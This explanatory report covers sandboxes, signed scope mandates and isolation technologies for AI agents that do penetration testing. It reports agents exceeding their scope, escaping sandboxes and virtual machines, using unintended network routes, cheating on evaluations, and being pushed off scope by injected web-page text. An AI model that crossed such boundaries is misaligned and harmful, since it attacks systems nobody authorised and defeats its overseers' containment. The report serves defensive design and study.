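# Sandboxes and declared mandates for AI agents that do offensive security work

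## Offensive security agents and the boundaries they work within

Offensive security means attacking computer systems with their owners' permission, to find weak points before criminals do. AI agents can now do much of this work, which human specialists have done for decades. The people who run these agents rely on a sandbox and a mandate to keep them within limits. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits which files, machines and networks the agent's code can reach. A mandate is a declaration of which targets the agent may attack, what actions it may take and when. Professional testers also call it the scope or the rules of engagement. Both safeguards can fail. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) describes how agents under test at OpenAI got out of their sandbox in July 2026 and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that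 hosts AI models and datasets.

### What an offensive agent does

An agent is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, running in a loop where it plans, uses tools and acts on the results. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and split the loop into eight stages, from reading the task to reviewing the agent's own output. The agent does most of its work between those two stages, where it repeatedly picks an action, carries it out and reads what came back.

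On its own, a language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, carries out its actions and records them. When an agent scans a network, the model writes a command, the harness runs it, and the output returns to the model as text. The harness is therefore a natural place to check an agent's actions before they happen, but checking there is not sufficient, because a single approved command can start a program that takes many further actions that do not pass through the harness.

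A full attack starts with reconnaissance and scanning, to learn which machines exist and what they run. The agent then looks for a vulnerability and exploits it to get in. Once inside, it may gain more access, set up a way to return and copy data out. Shahriar and colleagues found that research on offensive agents clusters around finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, where an agent learns immediately whether an exploit worked and can try again. They also found that offensive agents act with more autonomy than defensive ones, which often need a person's approval before they change anything. Each company chooses how much authority to give an agent, so the same model can advise a human at one company and run whole attacks unattended at another.

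### Practice systems and live ones

A capability evaluation tests the most a model can do. AI developers and governments run these evaluations, often before a model's release, to learn how dangerous it could be if misused. The simplest form is the capture-the-flag task, in which the agent must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, points out that even expert-level capture-the-flag tasks exercise individual skills, whereas a real attack chains together dozens of steps across many machines. So AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must get from initial access to a final goal.

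Evaluators commonly switch off a model's cyber safeguards for these tests. AISI does so to measure maximum capability, and until the summer of 2026 it also gave agents internet access as standard. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refuses 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get round a model's refusals. With refusals like that in place, an evaluation would measure how often the model refuses as much as how skilled it is. But switching the safeguards off means running the least restrained version of a very capable model, so evaluators have to rely on the sandbox for containment that the safeguards would otherwise help provide.

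In a penetration test, a client hires a tester to attack its own systems, usually live ones, and report the weaknesses found. *Legal Boundaries of AI Penetration Testing*, a guide from XBOW, a company that sells AI-run tests, describes how using an agent changes this work. A human tester who finds an unexpected connection can stop and ask whether it is in scope, but the testing platform has to make an agent pause. If it doesn't, and the agent moves from an approved application into a neighbouring system, the move may count as unauthorised access under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or the UK Computer Misuse Act, even if it causes no damage. A client may also be unable to give permission for everything an agent can reach from an application, because owning the application doesn't mean owning the cloud services it depends on.

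It is harder to say how often agents exceed their limits. XBOW cites an April 2026 Cloud Security Alliance study in which 53% of organisations reported AI agents exceeding their intended permissions at least occasionally. That figure appears to cover AI agents in general, not offensive security agents specifically, and XBOW has a commercial interest in the subject.

In an evaluation on a practice network, every real machine is off limits, and the evaluator can in principle contain the agent by cutting the network off from the outside world. A penetration tester can't isolate the target this way, because it is a live machine with other live machines around it.

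### Why permission is hard to enforce

The usual safeguard on an AI system is a filter that recognises and blocks harmful requests or actions, but an offensive security agent has to carry out such actions to do its job. An exploit it runs against a client's server may be identical to one it runs against a stranger's, and the contract that authorises the first doesn't appear in the command. A filter strict enough to block the illegal attack would therefore also block the authorised one.

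Developers address part of this problem by vetting users. OpenAI applies a stricter boundary to accounts it considers higher risk. It also reserves a more permissive version of its newest model for approved security users, whom it still monitors, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Vetting helps to keep these tools away from criminals. O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* relays a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that since September 2026 attackers have been using agent software designed for penetration testing against organisations that had not requested a test. However, vetting does not prevent an approved customer's agent from acting on the wrong machine.

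Network access also doesn't establish what an agent is authorized to test. Two computers can exchange traffic if a route exists and no firewall blocks it, but people set up routes for many reasons, such as backups, software updates or a project that ended years ago. An agent may therefore be able to reach a machine it is forbidden to test. As Raftari puts it, "Network reachability alone does not encode authorization." A written scope, however careful, has no effect on a running program until someone translates it into routes, accounts, permissions and rules that a computer can apply. The Australian government's guidance *Securing AI testing environments*, of November 2026, therefore warns against relying on prompts or built-in model safeguards alone.

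### One target and one neighbour

Suppose a retailer hires a firm to test its web shop. The shop runs on one server, and a payroll server on the same network belongs to an outside contractor. The mandate permits attacks on the shop between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., forbids deleting anything, and puts the payroll server out of bounds. The agent runs on a machine the testers supply, inside a sandbox with three boundaries.

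The file boundary limits what the agent's code can read and change on the testers' machine. It should allow access to a working folder and the agent's tools, but not to the harness's settings, the logs or other clients' data. The network boundary limits where traffic leaving the sandbox, called egress, can go. Here, it can go only to the shop. The credential boundary limits which passwords, keys and access tokens the agent holds and what each one opens. The agent might get only one test account on the shop.

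Even if all three work perfectly, the payroll server can still be in danger. The agent breaks into the shop, as the client asked, and finds a stored password for the payroll server, which the shop's server can reach. The agent's commands now run on the client's machine, which the testers' sandbox doesn't control. This is an indirect route, meaning a way out of the sandbox through a service the agent is allowed to use. Evaluations on practice networks have indirect routes too, for example through an internal server that supplies software packages to the sandbox and has its own internet connection.

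At this point, the mandate protects the payroll server only if something enforces it. An enforcement point is a component outside the agent's control that allows or refuses each action. It can only check actions that it can detect. A gateway between the testers' machine and the shop detects the permitted traffic to the shop, but may miss the onward connection from the shop to the payroll server. The client could block that connection with a firewall rule between the two servers. The testers could also require a person's approval before the agent uses any password it has found or moves to a second machine. XBOW recommends a mandatory review at that kind of step.

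Downstream controls are safeguards that act after the sandbox or rely on it. Run separation keeps one run of an agent from passing files or messages to the next. Credential limits make a stolen key expire quickly or give access to very little. Monitoring looks for activity outside the mandate, and a stop procedure lets the operators halt the agent and cut its access. *Securing AI testing environments* calls for short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly and shutdown procedures that they have tested.

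These controls tend to act late. If a monitor raises an alarm when the agent logs in to the payroll server, the unauthorised access has already happened. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, said in a statement on the incidents of summer 2026 that detection after the fact "will not be enough". Some downstream controls also depend on the sandbox more than their designers may realise; a log, for example, is good evidence only as long as the agent can't edit it.

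### Capability in December 2026

The latest government measurement is AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), dated 1 December. Zero Energy is the hardest simulated company network AISI has built, and it has no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models solved it without human help in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. In April, AISI had reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to completely solve a much weaker network, in 3 out of 10 attempts.

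AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards and ran the test without internet access. The network ran automated security software, but no team of people or AI responded to alarms. It was small, with no cloud services or real users, so the models had less to navigate but fewer ways in. One Windows protection was off because it clashed with the simulation. By mistake, the models started with more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though without login credentials. The NCSC cautioned, Help Net Security reports, that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Thesis9 notes that AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", and a larger budget or a human guiding the agent might well raise it.

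The most instructive detail for sandbox designers is that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The models used this unintended route, which had gone unnoticed despite careful preparation. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure, that a specialist security firm helped to build it and that the NCSC reviewed the design.

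### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on whether these boundaries hold comes in four kinds. One is engineering designs, including official guidance, which explain how a control should work and which routes it would close. A fair amount of this material now exists. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026), for example, describes voluntary US guidance on test sandboxes from a group of agencies led by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency. But a design, even a reviewed one like Zero Energy's, shows only what a control is intended to do.

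Controlled tests measure how often an agent gets past a boundary. In March 2026, AISI released SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. Tests like this allow fair comparisons between models and between set-ups, but they cover only the weaknesses the testers thought to include. Their scores can also be misleading, since AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

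Incident reports can reveal ways that agents cross boundaries that nobody anticipated. AISI's *Incident Report*, of August 2026, found that agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a single challenge. However, the organisation that ran the agents usually writes the report, holds the logs and decides what to publish. Raftari sorts claims about the 2026 incidents into three levels of evidence and places these first-party accounts in the top level because nothing better is available, but concedes that an analysis built on them cannot claim forensic independence.

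Restart procedures are the steps an organisation takes before it resumes work after a failure. They should include re-verification, a fresh check of boundaries, credentials, saved state and mandate. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes one such restart. After its incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs its tests. It resumed most of the work around the start of October. An account like this shows which failures the organisation took seriously, but it is the organisation's own description and does not measure whether the new controls work. A few months without a reported incident would be equally consistent with better controls and with incidents that nobody noticed.

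## Declared mandates and how they are enforced

Companies wrote mandates for human penetration testers long before agents did any of the work, mainly for legal reasons. Written permission distinguishes a tester from an intruder, and both sides keep a copy in case they later disagree about what the client allowed.

GitLab's *Red Team Rules of Engagement* is a public example of a declared mandate. GitLab, a software company, has its own staff attack its systems as an exercise. Most systems that GitLab manages are in scope by default, though some need approval from its legal department. Systems that other companies run for GitLab are also in scope, but the testers often need the owner's permission to test them.

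Human testers can fill the gaps in such documents with common sense, but an agent may not stop to ask, and it works fast enough to find many machines that nobody considered when the client signed. *ScopeBench* (2026), which introduces tests of whether agents keep to their limits, points out that a real flaw on an out-of-scope machine is worthless to the tester and may be evidence of a crime.

An agent can also leave its scope unintentionally. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (dos Santos, 2026) lists causes including a web page that redirects the agent to someone else's site and a domain name that starts to point to a different machine during the test. The target's owner, or a criminal who broke in earlier, can also plant text in a web page telling the agent that it now has permission to attack a production database. Planting instructions in material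 that a model will read is known as prompt injection. A human tester would dismiss such a message, but a language model receives it as text, just as it receives its real instructions.

### What a mandate contains

Raftari proposes a signed, machine-readable manifest for every run. The table shows the manifest's fields filled in for the retailer's web shop test described earlier.

| Field | What it declares | In the retailer's test |
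|---|---|---|
| Targets | Machines, addresses or web paths the agent may attack | The web shop's server |
| Forbidden destinations | Places the agent may never contact | The contractor's payroll server |
| Data classes | Kinds of data the agent may read or copy | Test account records, but no customer payment details |
| Actions | Kinds of operation the agent may carry out | Scanning, logging in and exploiting flaws, but no deletion |
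| Expiry | When the permission ends | 6 a.m. |
| Safe exits | Acceptable ways to stop without finishing | Blocked, abstain, request review, terminate |

Raftari would have the harness offer the agent safe exits as actions, alongside its scanning and attack tools. Raftari reasons that an agent with an impossible task and no acceptable way to give up will keep searching, and that the longer it searches, the more likely it is to start probing the limits placed on it. Raftari would also force a review when the agent fails repeatedly, finds real infrastructure in what should be a simulation, or can't tell whether a target is simulated.

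Other designs add fields recording who gave permission to whom, which matters because the client and the firm running the agent are often different organisations. The authorisation token that dos Santos describes identifies the client's signing key, the operator, the engagement and the specific copy of the harness that may use it. It also includes a single-use number so that nobody can reuse an old token.

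The sample file in AEGIS's *Scope and safety*, the documentation for a penetration-testing tool, records who signed the authorisation and when, and expires a month later. It also limits the tool to five requests a second. But the sample puts its bans on destructive requests and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops responding, in a free-text notes field. A program can easily compare a hostname with a list, but it has to interpret a written note before it can apply it.

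The ownership of each listed target also needs checking. Testing firms can ask a client to prove control of a domain name by publishing an agreed value in the domain's settings. This doesn't prove control of the machine behind the name, which may belong to a hosting company and serve hundreds of other customers. The client can also point the name to a different address at any time. A sound check therefore covers both the name and the address, and the enforcement point has to repeat it during the test. For evaluations with fictional targets, Raftari recommends searching beforehand for real organisations with the same names.

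### The allow rule

Raftari gives a rule by which the enforcement point applies the manifest to each proposed action *a*:

Allow(*a*) = 1[*a* ∈ *A*] × 1[resource(*a*) ∈ *W*] × 1[risk(*a*) < τ] × 1[*q* = valid]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. *A* is the set of permitted actions and *W* is the list of permitted resources, such as machines. The risk of the action must fall below a threshold, τ. *q* is an authorisation lease, a permission that expires and must be renewed before further action, including after a pause. Because the rule multiplies the four results, a single 0 makes the product 0 and the enforcement point refuses the action. A system that added up points instead could let a very low risk score make up for a wrong target. For sensitive actions, Raftari would also require separate approval from a person or another automated check.

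The rule has no separate test for data classes, so whoever builds it has to express a limit on reading customer records through the action list or the risk score. Raftari also doesn't specify how to score the risk of a single action. Dos Santos offers one method for industrial equipment, which adds terms for the action, the importance of the machine, the protocol, the privileges involved and how far damage could spread.

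If the enforcement point keeps actions and resources in two separate lists, it can allow combinations that the client did not authorize. Suppose a client allows scanning on two servers but exploitation on only one. Exploitation is on the action list and both servers are on the resource list, so the agent would be allowed to exploit either server. Dos Santos avoids this by checking the target and the action as a pair.

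### One night on the web shop

Suppose the retailer's testers score risk from 0 to 10, set the threshold at 6 and issue leases that last an hour. At 11 p.m. the agent asks to test the shop's login page for a common flaw. Testing for flaws is a permitted action, the shop is a permitted resource, the risk score is 3 and the lease has 40 minutes left. All four tests give 1, so the harness runs the command.

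Half an hour later the agent finds the stored password for the payroll server and asks to log in there. The enforcement point refuses because the payroll server is not on the resource list. Logging in is a permitted action, the risk score of 5 is within the limit and the lease is still valid, but the one failed check makes the product 1 × 0 × 1 × 1 = 0. The agent can still record the password as a finding, which is useful to the retailer, and return to the shop.

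Then the agent notices that the shop loads its product photos from another server under the shop's own domain. The mandate lists only the shop's server, so the rule gives 0, although the retailer may well have wanted the photo server tested. Had the mandate listed every name under the domain, the rule would have given 1, even if the server belonged to a hosting company that had not agreed to the test. The formula has no value for "unclear", so the harness needs a safe exit for such cases. The agent requests a review, a member of the testing team calls the retailer, and the retailer finds out who runs the server. If a hosting company runs it, the server stays out of bounds unless the company gives permission and the retailer signs a new mandate. The agent can keep testing the shop in the meantime.

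The rule does not stop the agent from reaching the payroll server indirectly through the shop's server. If the agent submits a program to run on the shop's server and that program connects to the payroll server, the enforcement point registers a permitted action on a permitted resource, and the rule gives 1. The client's own firewall between the two servers therefore still matters.

### The mandate in the prompt and outside it

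The simplest way to give an agent its mandate is to write it into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it starts. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for penetration testing, explains that this gives no guarantee because a prompt changes which outputs are likely but doesn't filter what the harness executes. Without another safeguard, the chance of a violation is at least the chance that the model issues an out-of-scope command. *Agentic Security* argues that this chance is at least as high as the success rate of prompt injection against the model, but that holds only where someone is trying to push the agent out of scope. On a target with no planted instructions, the rate depends on the model's own mistakes and persistence, and it may not be low either. *ScopeBench* estimates that agents crossed a stated boundary in 13% to 66% of runs, depending on the model, when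 the only path to the goal lay across it.

When enforcement happens outside the model, the model's goals matter much less. The check gives the same result whether the agent reached its decision through sound reasoning, by error or because a web page misled it. *Agentic Security* compares this to the reference monitor in operating systems, a component that checks each access to a protected resource and that ordinary programs cannot alter or bypass. The argument is sound, provided that every action passes through the check and the check is correct.

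Some vendors describe how their own products enforce mandates. AEGIS's makers report that every request passes through a single component that applies the scope file. In *AI Operational Guardrails*, Praetorian says it enforces limits in code as well as in prompts. It says an agent on its platform can use only the tools on a declared list and can hand part of a job only to agents on a permitted list.

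The check also needs the scope of the specific engagement. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models as judges of an agent's proposed actions. Seven of them missed nearly every violation when they were given general safety rules without the engagement's scope.

Nobody subject to the mandate should be able to rewrite it. The usual protection is a cryptographic signature, which stops matching if anyone changes the text. Dos Santos's current design uses one secret key both to create and to check the signature. The harness needs that key to check the mandate, so anyone who controls the harness could also forge a mandate from the client. Dos Santos therefore recommends a pair of keys. The client would sign with a private key that only it holds, and the harness would hold a public key that can check signatures but can't create them.

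It makes sense to put the mandate in the prompt even when the enforcement point is strong. An agent given its limits can plan within them instead of attempting actions that will be refused. It may also recognise an out-of-scope machine that the enforcement point has misclassified.

### Instructions instead of claims

The wording of a limit in the prompt may also matter. After models under test reached real systems in the summer of 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out practices for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Anthropic asks them to state the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in every prompt, and to phrase boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access").

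Telling an agent that it has no internet access has the same effect as telling it not to use the internet, as long as the sandbox works. If someone has left a connection open by mistake, the claim is false but the instruction still applies. An agent that has read the claim and then reaches a live website could conclude that the sandbox is broken and stop. But it could also conclude that the website is part of the simulation, and that attacking it is part of the exercise. Anthropic suspects that something like this contributed to its own incidents, in which the prompt wrongly said there was no internet access. An agent that has read the instruction doesn't have to work out whether the website is real, because it has been told not to use the internet, real or simulated.

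This is sensible advice and takes little effort to follow. But Anthropic presented it without a test comparing the two wordings, and its investigation was still under way, so the size of the effect is unknown. An instruction is also only text in a prompt. Raftari says bluntly that "'No internet access' is not a control." Anthropic pairs the instruction with a sandbox that testers verify before every evaluation, and with a monitor that is given the scope and ends the exercise if a run goes outside it.

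### The OWASP standard

OWASP's *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* (2026), or APTS, is the most detailed public attempt to turn these ideas into requirements. OWASP is a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security. Version 0.1.0, from April 2026, has 173 requirements in eight areas, including scope enforcement, human oversight and resistance to manipulation. Each requirement is a "must" or a "should" and belongs to one of three tiers. The project's overview page, OWASP's *APTS*, lists 72 requirements in tier 1, 85 more in tier 2 and 16 more in tier 3, which is meant for critical infrastructure and the most autonomous systems.

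Tier 1 makes mandatory much of what this section has described so far. Platforms must validate the rules of engagement, check scope before each action, respect time limits and keep lists of systems that are always off limits. The tier 1 requirement "Action Allowlist Enforcement External to the Model" describes the same outside enforcement point discussed above. Another, "Authority Claim Detection & Rejection", addresses attempts to give an agent new permissions through text on a web page. *Who Watches the Robot Hacker?* (2026), a blog post on the standard, explains a third, "Immutable Scope Enforcement Architecture", as scope enforcement that nobody can modify, even through a compromised agent. Tier 2 requires platforms to treat the software that runs the agent as an untrusted component.

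OWASP does not prescribe a file format for the mandate. Hinotoi-agent's *docs* (2026), which the project accepted in April, adds an optional template for machine-readable rules of engagement, with examples in three common formats.

The standard also defines four levels of autonomy. At level 1, Assisted, a person chooses the target and the technique, and the agent carries out one technique at a time. At level 2, Supervised, the agent can chain several steps within one phase of the test, but needs approval to move from reconnaissance to exploitation. At level 3, Semi-Autonomous, the agent runs complete attacks inside boundaries that people approved beforehand. At level 4, Autonomous, the agent manages campaigns against many targets and finds new ones, while people review summaries. The mandate matters more at each higher level. A level 1 operator picks every target and can catch a mistake in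 the scope file, but at level 4 there may be nobody watching when the agent reaches the wrong machine.

The standard has weaknesses as a source of assurance. OWASP has no certification body for it and requires no outside audit, so a company can assess its own platform and publish the result. *Who Watches the Robot Hacker?* also objects that nearly everyone who wrote the standard worked for Astra Security, which sells an autonomous testing platform, and suggests treating it as "a strong first draft from a biased source". That seems fair. An independent group would probably have chosen most of the same requirements, and OWASP now counts 14 contributors and still classes the standard as an incubator project.

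Buyers should also be cautious about claims of conformance, because even a thorough assessment against APTS would not establish whether the test's findings are any good. The Cloud Security Alliance covers that question in a separate standard, APAS.

### Can the scope stay fixed while the agent explores?

*Who Watches the Robot Hacker?* raises a more fundamental objection. The purpose of discovery is to find things nobody knew about, and OWASP expects a level 4 agent to find new targets and bring them into the test, yet it also requires the agent's scope to be immutable. The blog post concludes that the standard doesn't explain how this freedom and constraint fit together.

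Finding a machine and having permission to attack it are separate matters, so an agent can keep adding machines to its network map while the rule for what it may attack stays the same. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) proposes one way to keep them separate. Each time the agent discovers a machine, a separate model compares it with the authorised scope and estimates the probability that it falls inside. The system automatically allows or refuses clear cases and sends the rest to a person. In the paper's example, the scope covers every name under example.com except staging.example.com, and the agent finds internal-staging.example.com. Read literally, the scope includes the new name because it excludes only one staging name, but the client quite possibly meant to exclude all staging systems. The model might give a probability of 0.55, in which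 case a person decides.

The paper stresses that its model always gives the same answer to the same question, which a chatbot might not. That makes the check easier to audit, but the model can still repeat the same wrong answer every time. For plain lists of names and addresses, an ordinary program would be safer than any model because it can apply the list exactly. The model is worth using only where the client's wording is ambiguous.

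dos Santos's design has a stricter answer. The list of permitted hosts starts with the engagement's own target, and nothing that the agent discovers can add to it. Decisions made during a session can narrow the signed scope but never widen it. If the client wants to include a new machine, it signs a new grant. On this reading "immutable" means that the agent can't change the scope, while the client still can, and most of the contradiction disappears.

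Some conflict remains between fixed scope and target discovery. A client who wants broad discovery will be tempted to authorise broad patterns, such as every name under its domain, and each pattern permits attacks in advance on machines that nobody has looked at, including ones that other companies own. A client who writes a narrow scope will get a stream of review requests, and a level 4 agent that waits for a person several times an hour is not really operating at level 4. The standard leans towards caution, since its fixed scope is a tier 1 "must", whereas "Dynamic Scope Adjustment and Target Discovery" is a tier 3 "should". A platform that can't reconcile the two would do better to give up some discovery.

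### A signed scope put to the test

Standards and designs can't show whether agents obey a mandate or whether a working system enforces one. dos Santos, who develops NeuroSploit, an open-source testing harness with the signed authorisation token described above, ran checks on one fixed version of the harness in September 2026. It accepted a valid token, refused an altered one and one signed with the wrong key, and flagged an expired one. When the local settings included a host outside the signed grant, the harness dropped that host from its scope.

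Then dos Santos started a run whose main target lay outside the grant. The harness should have refused to begin, but it carried out reconnaissance on the target and logged the start of the engagement as allowed. The token limited which hosts the agents could add, but no code checked the main target against the token at the start. All 312 of the project's automated tests passed on the same version, including 27 for the parts that handle authorisation and scope.

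The flaw is simple to fix, and dos Santos lists it as the first repair. It is also easy to miss, because the design states the right rule and the test results show no failures. The reported checks did not include several of the harder cases in dos Santos's test plan, such as redirects to out-of-scope sites and domain names that change address during a run. Dos Santos also found no signed and enforceable scope grants in the published material on four other systems, though their code may contain controls that the material doesn't mention.

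It is not yet known how much an outside enforcement point reduces violations in practice. Raftari proposes an experiment in which some agents would get their scope only as written instructions and others would also have software enforcing it. Raftari hypothesises that the second group would take fewer unauthorised external actions, after adjusting for how many tasks each group completes, but acknowledges that the wider framework has not been empirically validated.

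## Isolating files and the host machine

Software outside the model can enforce a mandate only as long as the agent can't tamper with that software. In many set-ups, this software runs on the same machine as the agent's code (the host), along with the logs, the harness's settings and sometimes files from other jobs. An agent that takes over the host can usually switch off the controls that run there. AISI classifies isolation along three axes: tooling (which tools the model can use), host (whether the model can escape onto or damage the machine that runs it) and network.

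### From tool call to kernel

Suppose the agent testing the retailer's web shop writes a script to collect its scan results, and a bug makes the script try to open a folder that holds another client's report.

A model's tool call is text that names a tool and its inputs. The harness can compare that text with a list of forbidden commands, but a command like "run this script" looks harmless. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that such filters classify a command's wording and miss its effects on files. Once the script is running, the harness can't follow what it does. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* therefore recommends enforcing file rules in the operating system, where they cover every process in the sandbox, however it started.

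To read a file, the script has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls files, memory and devices. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox that applies two kinds of rule to these requests, using features built into Linux. The first feature, seccomp, filters system calls by type. It would let the script open files but could refuse a request to load new code into the kernel. The second, Landlock, checks the file's path. The other client's folder isn't on the list of readable paths, so the kernel refuses to open it. The script gets a permission error, which the harness returns to the model as text.

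*Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) states this kind of guarantee compactly. Let *P* be a process and everything it starts, *W* the working folder and *R* the set of read-only paths:

writes(*P*) ⊆ *W* and reads(*P*) ⊆ *W* ∪ *R*

*P* can write only inside *W*, and can read only inside *W* or *R*. These limits also apply to everything that *P* starts, because otherwise the script could launch a second program to open the file for it.

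Some decisions depend on details known only when a program makes a system call, such as the address it wants to connect to. Sandlock passes these decisions to a supervisor, a separate program outside the sandbox. A hostile program might change the address after the supervisor checks it but before the kernel acts on it. To prevent this, the supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself. The kernel enforces path rules directly, so they don't have this problem. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks of what the sandbox allowed and blocked, and all ten results matched the policy. These results suggest that the sandbox works in ordinary use, but the checks didn't include attempts to defeat it.

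### Read-only mounts and disposable workspaces

A mount makes a folder visible inside the sandbox. The testers could mount the agent's tools as read-only and its working folder as read-write, and leave other clients' folders unmounted so that the agent's code has no path to them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three kinds of mount in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. It also warns about symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. The software has to follow a link before it checks the path, because otherwise a link inside a permitted folder can lead to a forbidden one.

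Write access to the working folder needs an exception for configuration files. NVIDIA recommends blocking the agent from changing any of them, even in that folder, because some contain commands that run automatically outside the sandbox. The same restriction should apply to the settings of a penetration-testing harness.

NVIDIA treats blocking writes outside the workspace as mandatory and blocking reads as recommended. For an agent doing offensive work, both should be mandatory, because details it reads about its environment could help it escape the sandbox. AISI once asked a sandboxed agent with very limited network access to learn what it could about its surroundings. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred the operator's full name and worked out part of the structure of the institute's cloud systems. It found some of this in domain names and certificates in its network configuration.

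A disposable workspace limits the damage from writes that the rules allow. Sandlock does this with copy-on-write, which leaves the original files unchanged and stores every change in a separate layer. The agent's code reads the changed version of a file if there is one and the original otherwise. At the end of the run, the operator can merge the changes into the originals, discard them or keep them for inspection. Discarding them also keeps passwords and tools from one client's test out of the next. But it can't undo effects outside the machine, such as the deletion of a record on the client's server.

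*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* notes that sandboxing can block legitimate commands that need files outside the sandbox, and several of the harnesses it compares leave sandboxing off by default.

### Four kinds of isolation

Even with rules on paths and system calls, the agent's code still calls the host's kernel directly. Other kinds of isolation put more layers between the code and the kernel.

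| Type | Shared with the host | What has to fail | Start-up time | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | The kernel, and files the rules allow | The host's kernel, the supervisor or the rules | About 6 ms | Poor fit for tools that need administrator rights |
| Container | The kernel | The host's kernel, the container software or its settings | About 300 ms | Packaged file systems to build and update |
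| User-space kernel | A reduced part of the kernel's interface | Usually the substitute kernel, then the host's kernel | About 200 ms | Slower file access, and some tools don't work |
| Small virtual machine | The processor and the software that runs virtual machines | That software, or the hardware protection under it | About 100 ms | Needs virtualisation support, and is harder to monitor from the host |

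The start-up times come from Wang and Zheng, whose own benchmark covers only Sandlock and Docker, a common container system. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a sandbox built on small virtual machines, gives a start-up time for them in the low hundreds of milliseconds. These differences matter little for a test that lasts all night. In the deployment described in *Caging the Agents* (2026), the model alone takes between half a second and three seconds to respond.

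A container gives a program its own view of files and other processes, but the program still sends its system calls to the host's kernel. gVisor's *Security Model* explains that this is risky because applications must be able to use the kernel's interface, and bugs behind it are sometimes exploitable. Process restrictions have the same weakness. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from the threats Sandlock addresses and recommend a small virtual machine for hostile code shared between customers. That exclusion makes sense for a coding assistant, but an offensive agent may be very good at finding kernel flaws.

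A user-space kernel is a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program. Google's gVisor uses one to handle most of the sandbox's system calls, so few reach the host's kernel. *Caging the Agents* found that gVisor added roughly 20 to 40 percent overhead to sequential file reads, with little effect on the agent's overall response time. The separation isn't complete. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) shows that gVisor sandboxes started from the same packaged file system may still share files in the host's memory, which can leak information through small timing differences.

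A small virtual machine, or microVM, runs its own full kernel. A program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, emulates a few simple devices for it. *SideKernel* (2026) argues that an agent that compromises the microVM's kernel must still get through the monitor to reach the host. *Tracekit Box* runs every job in a new microVM.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five products on one server with their default settings. Under the same heavy workload, the monitors of three small virtual machines used between 8 and 25 different system calls on the host, while gVisor used 41 and the container 62. The container leaked information that identified the host on 10 of 28 probes, gVisor on 2 and the virtual machines on at most 1. But gVisor exposed the fewest of 14 kernel features linked to past attacks, with 5 reachable by sandboxed code, compared with 11 for the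 container and 7 to 12 for the virtual machines. A reachable feature isn't necessarily exploitable, but the spread suggests that a product's settings can matter as much as its type.

Isolation also depends on updates. Two of the three virtual machine engines had flaws published in 2026 that could contribute to an escape. The third had none, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov do not count this in its favour because they found no sign of systematic public testing. The engines' developers generally released fixes on the day they announced a flaw, yet one product had stayed on the same engine version for 471 days. A well-updated container might be safer than a small virtual machine whose engine has gone that long without an update.

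Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped an ordinary full-sized virtual machine three times, even after the firm had fully updated the machine. The firm concludes that an off-the-shelf virtual machine exposes too much code to attack, and Schneier on Security's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) reprints that conclusion. Small virtual machines expose less code, which is a good reason to prefer them, but the experiment didn't include one. Evaluators can also put one sandbox inside another. According to Help Net Security's *Breaking out*, SandboxEscapeBench runs its containers inside virtual machines so that an agent that escapes a container is still confined.

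### Security tools need extra privileges

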